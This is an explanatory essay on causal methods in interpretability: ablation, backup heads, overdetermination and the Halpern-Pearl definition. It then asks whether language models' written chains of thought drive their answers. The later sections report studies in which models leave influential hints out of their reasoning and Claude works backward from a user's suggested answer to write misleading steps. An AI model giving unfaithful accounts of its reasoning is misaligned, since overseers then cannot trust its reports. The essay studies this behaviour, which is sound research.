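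The questions allow some shortcuts. Few airports bear an inventor's name, so a model could associate the relation with the answer and guess the inventor without working out the city. Surnames also have a limited range of lengths, so a random guess at the element would sometimes be right. The 20% in the last row is only four correct answers out of 20. But a model that relied entirely on such guesses should do about equally well on all four versions. Astra's accuracy falls as the question adds steps, which suggests that it follows at least some of them.

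Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that this design explains the improvement. If so, the loop lets Astra return to the facts in its early layers after it has found a bridge entity, which back-patching and Zhang and colleagues' looped network made possible in smaller models. According to Subramani, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. The comparison can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't include a version of Astra without the loop.

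## Why can removing a cause leave its effect unchanged?

Without the Texas step, Claude might still have answered "Austin", because the shortcut could have supplied the answer. That wouldn't show that the Texas step did nothing when it was present. Every ablation has this weakness, because it measures what happens without a component, and a component can help produce a result that would have happened anyway. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define causation, and one of their solutions closely resembles an experiment on networks.

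### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis based an account of causation on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In his account, an event $e$ depends causally on an event $c$ if $e$ would not have occurred without $c$ (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). The but-for test in law uses much the same idea.

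Lewis thought that an effect's dependence on an event was enough to make the event a cause, but not necessary. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator, and B holds his fire when he sees A shoot. The death doesn't depend on A taking aim, because B would have fired instead. Lewis therefore also counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences connects it to the effect. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet in turn depends on A taking aim, while no such chain connects B to the death.

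This solution fails if the backup process continues until the effect occurs, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's equally accurate one arrives. Billy's rock is in flight while hers is, so whether the bottle breaks never depends on her rock. Under Lewis's 1973 account, her throw therefore doesn't count as the cause. If both rocks hit at once, neither throw passes the but-for test. Lewis set such cases of overdetermination aside because he thought people had no clear judgement about them. Anyone explaining how a network reached its answer can't set them aside, because the explanation has to mention one pathway, the other or both.

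In 2000, Lewis proposed testing whether an event is a cause by altering it slightly instead of removing it. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. However, this test counts too many events as causes. Rain in December can delay a forest fire from January to February, but few people would say that the rain caused the fire.

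### Holding Billy's miss fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test in their definition of causality, but applied it with some facts held fixed. They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The definition describes a situation using variables and equations that connect them.

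For the bottle, $ST$ and $BT$ record whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \lnot SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH.$$

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Both throw, so $BH$ is 0 and the other four variables are 1.

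Under the modified definition, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ must really have happened. There must also be another value $x'$ and a set of variables $W$ such that changing $X$ to $x'$, while holding $W$ at its actual values $w$, prevents the outcome:

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\lnot\varphi.$$

Finally, $X$ must contain nothing superfluous. If a dropped cigarette caused a fire, the cigarette together with a sneeze doesn't count as a cause. When $W$ is empty, the condition in symbols is the ordinary but-for test.

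If we remove Suzy's throw and hold nothing fixed, $SH$ becomes 0, $BH$ becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, so we can hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0. If we then remove Suzy's throw, $BS = 0 \lor 0 = 0$ and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because without it $SH$ is still 1 and the bottle breaks whichever variables we hold at their actual values. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that automatically identifies $BH$ as the variable to hold fixed.

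The analysis needs the variables for the hits. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a model with only $BS = ST \lor BT$ can't distinguish simultaneous hits from one rock arriving first. In a network, the corresponding information is in the parts' activations, which researchers can record during the intact run.

Holding $BH$ at 0 while removing Suzy's throw is like ablating a head while freezing its backup at its intact output. In the invented example at the start, ablating head A cost 1.0 points when head B could respond and 3.0 when it was frozen. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the general principle of isolating causation along one path by fixing the variables off that path at their actual values. If we also froze $SH$, Suzy's throw would appear to do nothing, because it works only through her hit. Similarly, freezing every later head would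 hide the effect of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which work through the name movers. Path patching avoids this by leaving the path under study free to change.

Holding $BH$ at 0 also creates a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Freezing a backup is equally artificial, since its output is computed as if the name movers' output were still in the stream. The result is therefore evidence about what the ablated part contributed in the intact run, but it doesn't predict how the model would behave without that part.

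### When either cause would have been enough

In Halpern's example of overdetermination, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. The original definition lets us suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. (Halpern and Pearl needed a further condition to keep such suppositions from making Billy's throw a cause.) The modified definition lets us hold other events fixed only as they actually happened, so the match is still dropped when we test the lightning, and the forest would burn without the lightning. The same holds when we test the match, so under this definition the cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of it.

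Halpern sees merit in both results. The original definition matches the ordinary judgement that the lightning caused the fire, while the modified one distinguishes a fire that either event could have started alone from a fire that needed both. He also shows that the result depends on the model's level of detail. Suppose the model also records how the fire started, with separate variables for lightning alone, the match alone and both together. If the first two are held at 0, removing the lightning now prevents the fire, so each event is a full cause even under the modified definition.

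Other accounts are based on sufficiency. J. L. Mackie (1965) treated a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. When two rocks hit the bottle at once, each is sufficient to break it, so both are causes. Preemption is harder for such accounts because Billy's throw was also sufficient. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) shows that one simple definition of this kind wrongly counts his throw as a cause. To exclude it, a sufficiency account also has to depend on which process ran to completion.

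A case in Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) bears directly on ablation. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Under Halpern's modified definition, Julie alone is the cause if she could have given nothing. But if her only alternative was half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved Bob, because two half doses are still lethal. Jane then becomes part of the cause, although she did the same thing in both cases. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status shouldn't depend on Julie's options, and prefers to count anything that contributes as a cause.

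Researchers choose such an alternative whenever they choose a replacement value for an attention head's output. Setting the output to zero is like supposing that Julie gave nothing, and replacing it with an average is like supposing that she gave half. That choice can affect whether another head then seems to matter.

### The same cases in a small network

Two systems can behave identically even when their behavior has different causes. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) gives an example in which a general and a major both order a private to charge. Both orders are causes if the private responds to either officer, but only the general's order is a cause if it blocks the major's. The private charges in the same circumstances in both versions.

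A network with two parts can show what different ablations reveal. Let $x$ be the input, $a$ and $b$ the activations of parts A and B, and $y$ the score for the right answer:

$$a = x, \qquad y = 4\min(1,\, a + b).$$

The minimum sets a ceiling. Without it, two active parts would add up. For overdetermination, let $b = x$, so both parts respond to the input. For preemption, let $b = x(1 - a)$, so A suppresses B. The table gives the score in each test.

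| Test | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Input on, nothing changed | 4 (A = 1, B = 1) | 4 (A = 1, B = 0) |
| A zeroed, B free to react | 4 | 4 |
| B zeroed | 4 | 4 |
| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| A zeroed, B frozen at its intact value | 4 | 0 |
| Input off, A switched on | 4 | 4 |
| Input off, B switched on | 4 | 4 |

In both arrangements, removing either part alone has no total effect, but removing both destroys the answer. Freezing B distinguishes the two arrangements. Under preemption, A has a direct effect of 4 and B has none, while under overdetermination both direct effects are 0. An irrelevant part would also have a direct effect of 0, so removing both parts together is necessary to show that they matter.

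Small alterations of the kind Lewis proposed don't help here. If A falls from 1 to 0.9 under preemption, B rises from 0 to 0.1 and the score stays at 4. Under overdetermination, the score stays at its ceiling despite the change. Deleting one written step from a chain of thought is also a but-for test and can fail for the same reasons.

### What single ablations miss in language models

Mueller argues that the problem predictably biases interpretability research toward missing real causes. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, both may be active, and either alone may bring the third close to its maximum activation. Someone who ablates them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. More varied prompts could reveal each neuron's effect, since some would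 activate only one of them.

Mueller also warns that if B depends on A and C depends on B, C doesn't necessarily depend on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Erasure in a network has the same structure. The early component affects the later one, which affects the output, yet ablating the early one may leave the output unchanged. So a circuit diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the answer doesn't establish that the answer depends on A.

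Keeping only the components that affect the answer can also leave out what activates them. An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found a feature that continues numbered lists, but the study's circuit did not show what activated that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, this time looking for what affected the feature's activation, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

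His main practical advice is to ablate a component when it is active, inject it (switch it on) when it is inactive, and keep it if either change matters. In the toy network, switching on either part raises the score from 0 to 4, so injection finds both parts, while single ablation found neither. Injection doesn't reveal which arrangement the parts are in.

Mueller accepts that contributions in real networks often add up, so that each part has a measurable effect. But researchers typically keep only the parts whose effect exceeds a threshold, so they can miss a cause shared among many parts if each part's effect is too small. Some kinds of computation may also be more redundant than others, in which case researchers would miss those kinds more often.

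In a case of preemption, single ablation finds the primary cause only if the backup is imperfect. Mueller expects it to find the primary cause and miss only the backup, but his own example doesn't support this. If Billy's throw is certain to break the bottle, removing Suzy's changes nothing, just as zeroing A changes nothing in the toy network. Heimersheim and Nanda openly assume an imperfect backup. They expect it to restore less than was lost, so that ablation usually still detects the original component.

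Removing a cause often leaves its effect unchanged, but not reliably. In Gong and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads directly contributed almost as much as the whole logit difference, yet ablating them one at a time reduced it by an average of only about 4% each. A researcher who ignored heads with an effect below 5% would probably discard most or all of them. Three of the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested fully compensated for the damage. Some of that recovery came from weaker copy suppression rather than from backups, but a researcher who measured only the total effect of ablation would still have missed the primary heads.

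### Has anyone found simultaneous causes in a large model?

It is unclear whether anyone has demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model since Mueller noted the gap in 2024. Several findings seem relevant but don't settle the question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but for artificial ones it cites a 2018 study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, which predates today's large models. Chen and colleagues found interchangeable connections in GPT-2 small, but that is not a large model, and the connections may be backups.

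*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studies why Qwen and Llama models overstate their confidence in their answers. In its experiments, ablating the ten highest-ranked components together had a much larger effect than ablating any one of them, but a much smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. Interchangeable parts would give a joint effect larger than the sum, because each would seem harmless until the others were gone. Parts that depend on each other would produce the observed pattern, since removing any one of them already causes most of the damage. However, the study covers only one behaviour, and one would not expect parts that look unimportant alone to be among the highest-ranked components.

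A demonstration would have to show that both pathways are active in the intact model, that each can produce the effect without the other, and that neither becomes more active when the other is removed. The two routes from Dallas to Austin are a plausible candidate because the attribution graph shows that both are active, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't test whether each is sufficient on its own.

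Whether an effect is overdetermined also depends on what counts as the effect. A logit would be overdetermined only if there were something like the ceiling in the toy network, but an answer is overdetermined whenever its lead is large enough, which is probably common. Halpern gives the example of an election that A wins by 17 votes to 2. At least eight of A's supporters would have had to vote for B to change the result. Under the modified definition, any eight of A's voters therefore form a cause, and there are 24,310 such groups. An answer supported by many components could have a similarly large number of causes, each consisting of more than one component.

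### What the alternatives cost and miss

Ablating sets of components is the most direct remedy, but the number of sets grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups combined. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Chen and colleagues show why the result can depend on the order. If either A or B is enough on its own, the search discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conditional co-ablation also reduces the computation needed, but only when the primary heads are known.

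Joint ablation can also mislead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes two components that cancel each other, one adding 2 to a score and the other subtracting 2. Removing both changes nothing, although removing either one would. The paper therefore sets a stricter standard: the model's output must stay the same whichever combination of the unimportant components is removed. There are too many combinations to check, so the method tests a sample. Even when removing two components together does change the output, this doesn't show that both were contributing to it. In the bottle example, the bottle survives if neither child throws, even though Billy's throw wasn't a cause of its breaking.

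Combining noising with denoising takes much less computation, because it only roughly doubles the number of tests. It also made the search more stable in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On the two-name task, one search method found circuits of 1,000 connections that varied with the random seed, and the average distance between them was about 90 connections greater with noising alone than with noising and denoising together. But the circuits found using both were not noticeably better at reproducing the model's behaviour when run alone. Researchers who rely on this usual test of a circuit therefore have little reason to look for the missing connections.

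Even the combination can miss a real contribution. In another of Halpern's examples, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots him:

$$D = (A \land B) \lor C.$$

Suppose all three act. Removing A changes nothing, because C still shoots. If nobody else acts, adding A also changes nothing, because B doesn't shoot. A would therefore fail both tests, and so would B. A two-step route alongside a shortcut could have the same structure, in which the two steps work only together and the shortcut works without them.

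Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what a part adds over every order in which the parts could be put back. In the toy network, whichever part comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 2. This at least gives credit to parts that single ablation misses. An interaction term measures how far two parts depart from simple addition:

$$I = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither}),$$

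where $v$ is the score with only the named parts in place. The table applies both measures to the four arrangements from the opening section, with a perfect backup in the case of preemption.

| Arrangement | Shapley value of each part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions that add up | 2 | 0 |
| Complementary pathways | 2 | +4 |
| Overdetermination | 2 | −4 |
| Preemption | 2 | −4 |

The Shapley values divide the credit among the parts, but they are the same in every row, so they don't show how the parts work together. Interaction terms separate the first three arrangements but not the last two. If researchers measure these terms by removing pairs of parts from the intact model, they also miss larger groups. With three interchangeable parts, for example, removing any two leaves the third to produce the answer, so every pair seems to have an interaction of 0.

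| Method | Tests for $n$ parts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating every set | $2^n$ | Whether a part was active or only in reserve |
| Ablating every pair | $n(n-1)/2$ | Groups of three or more, and pairs that cancel |
| Noising and denoising | $2n$ | Parts that need a partner and also have a backup |
| Shapley values | $2^n$, or fewer with sampling | How the parts are arranged |
| Interactions between pairs | $n(n+1)/2$ | Groups of three or more, and overdetermination versus preemption |
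| Ablating one part with the others frozen | $n$ | Simultaneous causes at a ceiling, and effects through frozen parts |

Only freezing distinguishes a primary cause from its backup, but it can miss simultaneous causes entirely. A practical order would be to find candidates by injection, ablate promising groups together to confirm that they matter, and then test each member with the others frozen to find out which ones produced the effect in the intact model.

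## When reasoning is written out, does the answer depend on it?

Researchers can also apply the but-for test to written reasoning by deleting a sentence from a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. This requires no access to the model's internals, but an unchanged answer is as hard to interpret as it is when they ablate an attention head.

### Two sources for one answer

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and first writes "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." When it then answers, attention heads can raise the score of "Austin" by copying it from the reasoning. Other components can also raise that score by working out the answer internally from the question, as they would if the model had written nothing.

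The latent route may also have produced the written reasoning. When the model wrote "Austin" in its second sentence, it could have worked from the word "Texas" or from a direct association with Dallas. If it used the association and later copied "Austin" into its answer, the answer would depend on the text even though the text describes a step the model didn't take.

In *How to Think Step-by-Step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on reasoning about invented categories. They found that several parallel pathways produced the answer, drawing on both the question and the reasoning the model had already generated. This doesn't establish that either source would be enough alone.

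### Early tests on the written text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced most of the tests still in use. They studied a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences.

In one test, the researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In a third, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the chain. In a fourth, the researchers replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. The table gives results for four of the tasks. A score of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer, and higher scores mean it changed the answer more often.

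| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without writing any reasoning. Its internal computation was enough to answer nearly every question, so cutting the written reasoning short would rarely change the answer, whether or not the model normally used it. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so answers can depend on written reasoning that barely improves them.

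Rewording barely affected accuracy on almost any task, which is evidence that the model's choice of words didn't encode hidden useful information. The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so this model apparently gained nothing from extra positions at which to compute. However, filler did help Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, in Greenblatt's tests.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. But a larger model is probably also better at reaching the answer without written reasoning, so it could keep its answer more often even if it used the text just as much. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to know the model's real reasoning process.

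### Three explanations for an unchanged answer

If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is removed, the model may not have used that reasoning at all. It may instead have used it while a latent route was available as a backup, which is called preemption. Or both routes may have contributed, with either one enough to determine the answer.

The invented numbers in the following table show how further interventions could separate these cases. Each entry is the score for the right answer minus the score for the answer that a false step implies. A positive number means the model still answers correctly.

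| Intervention | Text unused | Text used, latent route in reserve | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain intact | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No chain | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| False step inserted | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Latent route blocked, chain intact | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both routes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the chain leaves the answer correct in all three cases, so this test can't distinguish them unless researchers also measure the score. Inserting a false step is more informative. The answer stays the same if the text is unused, changes to match the false step if the text alone determines it, and could go either way if the two routes have equal and opposite effects. However, a model may correct the false step, in which case the answer stays the same even though the model normally relies on the text.

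Blocking the latent route avoids that problem. One way to block it is to give a fresh copy of the model the written reasoning without the question. Preventing the final position from attending to the question wouldn't be enough, because the model processed the question while it was writing, and the internal vectors at the positions of the written reasoning may already hold the answer. Blocking both the latent route and the written reasoning tests whether the model can reach the answer another way, such as by guessing from the wording of multiple-choice options.

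Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning changes the prompt but leaves every component working. The model can still answer without any repair if the question or the remaining text contains enough information. Robustness to deleted text therefore does not by itself demonstrate the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues showed by replacing a layer's output while the prompt stayed the same. Some components might respond to a missing sentence much as backup heads respond to missing name movers, but to establish that, researchers would have to compare the components' activity with and without the sentence.

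### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the deletion test to 16 models on up to six tasks, usually with several hundred questions per task. They had each model reason step by step, removed one sentence, and asked for the answer again. If $y$ is the original answer and $y_{-i}$ is the answer without sentence $i$ of $n$, then

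$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_{-i} \neq y].$$

Necessity is the share of sentences in the reasoning whose removal changes the answer. A second measure, sufficiency, is the share of sentences that each recover the answer when the model gets no other reasoning.

| Model | Necessity, sentiment of reviews | Sufficiency, sentiment | Necessity, school mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
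|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when its sentences are rarely necessary and it adds little accuracy. They conclude that most of the models produce decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter in models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

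The test keeps necessity low partly because the question stays in the prompt. A model judging the review "very, very slow" can still read those words after losing a sentence of its analysis, so the latent route is always available. The prompts for the sufficiency test also include the review, so a score of 98.2% doesn't mean that each sentence contains enough information to determine the answer.

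Second, the later sentences stay in place when one is deleted. One problem in the mathematics set asks how much a candle shrinks between 1:00 and 5:00 if it melts by 2 centimetres an hour. A model might write that the candle burns for 5 − 1 = 4 hours, and then that it becomes 2 × 4 = 8 centimetres shorter. Without the first sentence, the second still contains both the 4 and the 8. The model may have needed the first sentence to write the second, but deleting it afterwards can't show this. The test measures something like a sentence's direct effect on the answer, with the later text held fixed. Lanham and colleagues came closer to measuring the total effect when they inserted a mistake, because they let the model rewrite the rest.

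Redundancy probably explains part of the result for DeepSeek-V3.2. Writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy on the mathematics problems by 55 percentage points, yet removing a sentence changed the answer only 3.6% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and infer that the structure of the text helps but the particular steps don't matter. But each step may have mattered when the model wrote it, and the answer may have stayed the same because the remaining sentences repeated that step's result.

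The high scores have a different problem. On the sentiment task, o4-mini could see the review and had only two possible answers, so guessing would match its original answer about half the time. Given a single sentence, o4-mini recovered that answer only 1.6% of the time. Probably many replies contained no answer that the researchers' software could read, and the software counted these as changes. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected such an error on a news-sorting task, Claude Opus's necessity score fell from 73% to 3.5%. Their low necessity scores are safer, because a missing answer would normally count as a change and raise the score. The case for the benefits of reinforcement learning is much weaker, at least where it relies on o4-mini.

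A smaller experiment gives better evidence of how the two routes interact. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Necessity rose from 3% with a single cue to 35% with conflicting cues for Claude Opus, and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is what one would expect if both routes contribute, because a sentence of the reasoning can more easily change the answer when the review alone doesn't determine it.

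### Does a low score rule out redundancy?

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that a model with several working routes would seem decorative in their test. Their reply is what they call a redundancy bound. Suppose a model has $k$ independent routes, each sufficient for the answer. Removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so they argue that necessity can be no higher than $1/k$. It follows that

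$$k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}.$$

GPT-5.4's necessity on the sentiment task is 0.001, so the number of routes, $k$, can be at most 1,000. Basu and Chakraborty reverse this inequality and write that $k$ must be at least 1,000. They reject redundancy as an explanation because they consider that many routes implausible, but an upper limit of 1,000 doesn't rule out two routes.

Having two routes to the answer is enough to produce the observed score. If each route always produced the same answer on its own, removing a step from one would never change the answer, and necessity would be 0. Real routes sometimes fail, so necessity can be above 0. As an invented example, suppose that deleting any sentence disables the written route, and the latent route then gives the same answer in 999 out of 1,000 cases. Necessity would be 0.1%.

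The bound is informative only when necessity is high. DeepSeek-R1's necessity of 91.3% on mathematics gives a limit of 1.1 sufficient routes, so the model could have only one if the measurement is sound. Qwen3.5-122B's necessity of 0 on the sentiment task sets no limit. The bound can't rule out redundancy in the models that Basu and Chakraborty call decorative, although they say that the redundancy defence "collapses precisely" for those models.

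### Corrupting a step and measuring confidence

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured logits in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. Their score is the percentage by which the right answer's lead over the best alternative falls:

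$$100 \times \frac{\text{lead}_{\text{clean}} - \text{lead}_{\text{corrupted}}}{|\text{lead}_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

A score of 0 means the corruption had no effect, 100 means it erased the lead, and a negative score means the lead grew.

On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B both scored about 96 and Gemma 2 9B scored 61. All three were right at least 99% of the time on problems about invented categories, but their scores differed much more: 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. We can therefore infer little from a model's accuracy about how far it depends on its reasoning.

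Gemma's written reasoning affected its answer by working against it, since the model's lead grew by about half when the text was wrong and incomplete. The model was still almost always right with its reasoning intact, so a latent route must have been strong enough to outweigh the text's effect. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a complete causal disconnection between the reasoning and the answer, but a disconnected answer would score close to 0.

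Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, after which they say further steps contribute little. They define it as the step whose corruption does the most damage, but its position in their table varies from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. When it falls on the last step, there are no later steps in which to observe a decline. Corrupting a step also removes all the later ones, so they acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model relies little on that step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

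In one of their tests, which required matching brackets, a simple classifier could predict the number of open brackets from Gemma's internal vectors with 82% accuracy, but Gemma got every problem wrong. So finding information about an answer inside a model doesn't show that the model can use it.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) goes further by comparing the steps a model relies on with the steps that logically support its answer. But its measure takes the question as given throughout, so it doesn't count a latent route straight from the question to the answer as unfaithful.

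### How a model learns to skip its own reasoning

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, designed a task that makes the two routes easy to tell apart. They trained small, three-layer transformers on lines such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96.$$

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the written reasoning. A model can calculate 96 from that expression, which the researchers call stepwise reasoning, or directly from the first expression, which they call skip-step reasoning. If the training data has no errors, both methods predict every answer correctly.

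To find out which method a model had learned, Wang, Alazali and Zhong replaced the 18 in the text with a random number. Models trained on error-free data used the random number, so they had learned to rely on the text. The researchers suggest that training favours this method because it is simpler, with only one operation left to carry out. In support of this, when the researchers made the first expression harder, models kept using the text even when it had more errors.

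They then added errors to the training data by randomly replacing some of the numbers. When the written step had few errors, models still followed it. As its errors rose above a threshold, which depended on how many errors the question had, the models increasingly ignored it.

| Errors in the question | Errors in the written step | What the model did when the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Followed the text throughout training |
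| 10% | 10% | Followed the text at first, then spread its probability almost evenly over all numbers |
| 1% | 10% | Followed the text at first, then became undecided, then followed the question |

The three kinds of behaviour correspond to the three results for a false step in the invented table. The undecided stage is the easiest to misread because replacing the written number changes the model's answer. A test that records only whether the answer changed would show that the model used the text, but not that the question had equal influence.

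The model in the last row depended on its written reasoning at first, but less so with further training, because the question was a more reliable source. Wang, Alazali and Zhong warn that prolonged training on written reasoning could have the same effect in large models. That is plausible for questions a model can answer without writing out the steps. But their transformers had only one step to skip and were trained only to predict the next token, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do.

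### Causes that the text leaves out

Deletion tests measure whether the written reasoning influenced the answer. Other experiments test whether the reasoning mentions a hint added to the prompt. If the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits a cause, no matter how many other ways the model had to reach the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the first option was correct in every worked example in the prompt. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged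 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. For example, a prompt might say that a Stanford professor favours that answer, or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint but not without it. This happened in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs that used one of the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt.

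Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Yanda Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement.

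That standard matters a lot. A second method, which searched for keywords and referred only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor's opinion, the keyword method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the opinion decided its answer, and a keyword search doesn't separate the two. The same problem affects Young's finding that about 87.5% of the private reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The contrast is probably real, because it appears in all 12 models, but it measures only how often the text mentions a hint.

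Some of the answers counted as influenced by a hint may also have changed by chance. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and models' answers can vary randomly between runs. Chance changes would most affect the results for the hint about an earlier conversation, because it apparently changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. That hint also had the lowest acknowledgement rate, at 35.5%. If it didn't cause some of those changes, leaving it out of the reasoning was correct in those cases.

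Redundancy affects these experiments in the opposite direction. Young used a but-for test to identify influential hints, so he didn't count hints that contributed to an answer the model would have given anyway. If a hint points to the right answer and the model can also work that answer out, the hint may strengthen the answer without changing it. A chain of thought that leaves out such a hint would be incomplete, but Young would not have examined that chain of thought.

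In the clearest example of an omitted cause, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5, in a prompt that said the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.755, but 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. The attribution graph showed this division happening inside the model, with the 4 coming from the user's hint and the 5 from the multiplication Claude was about to do.

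In tests of the graph, suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8 each time. When the number in the hint was changed, Claude consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new number. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Claude always calculated 8 correctly, regardless of the hint. The graph couldn't explain why Claude attended to the hint.

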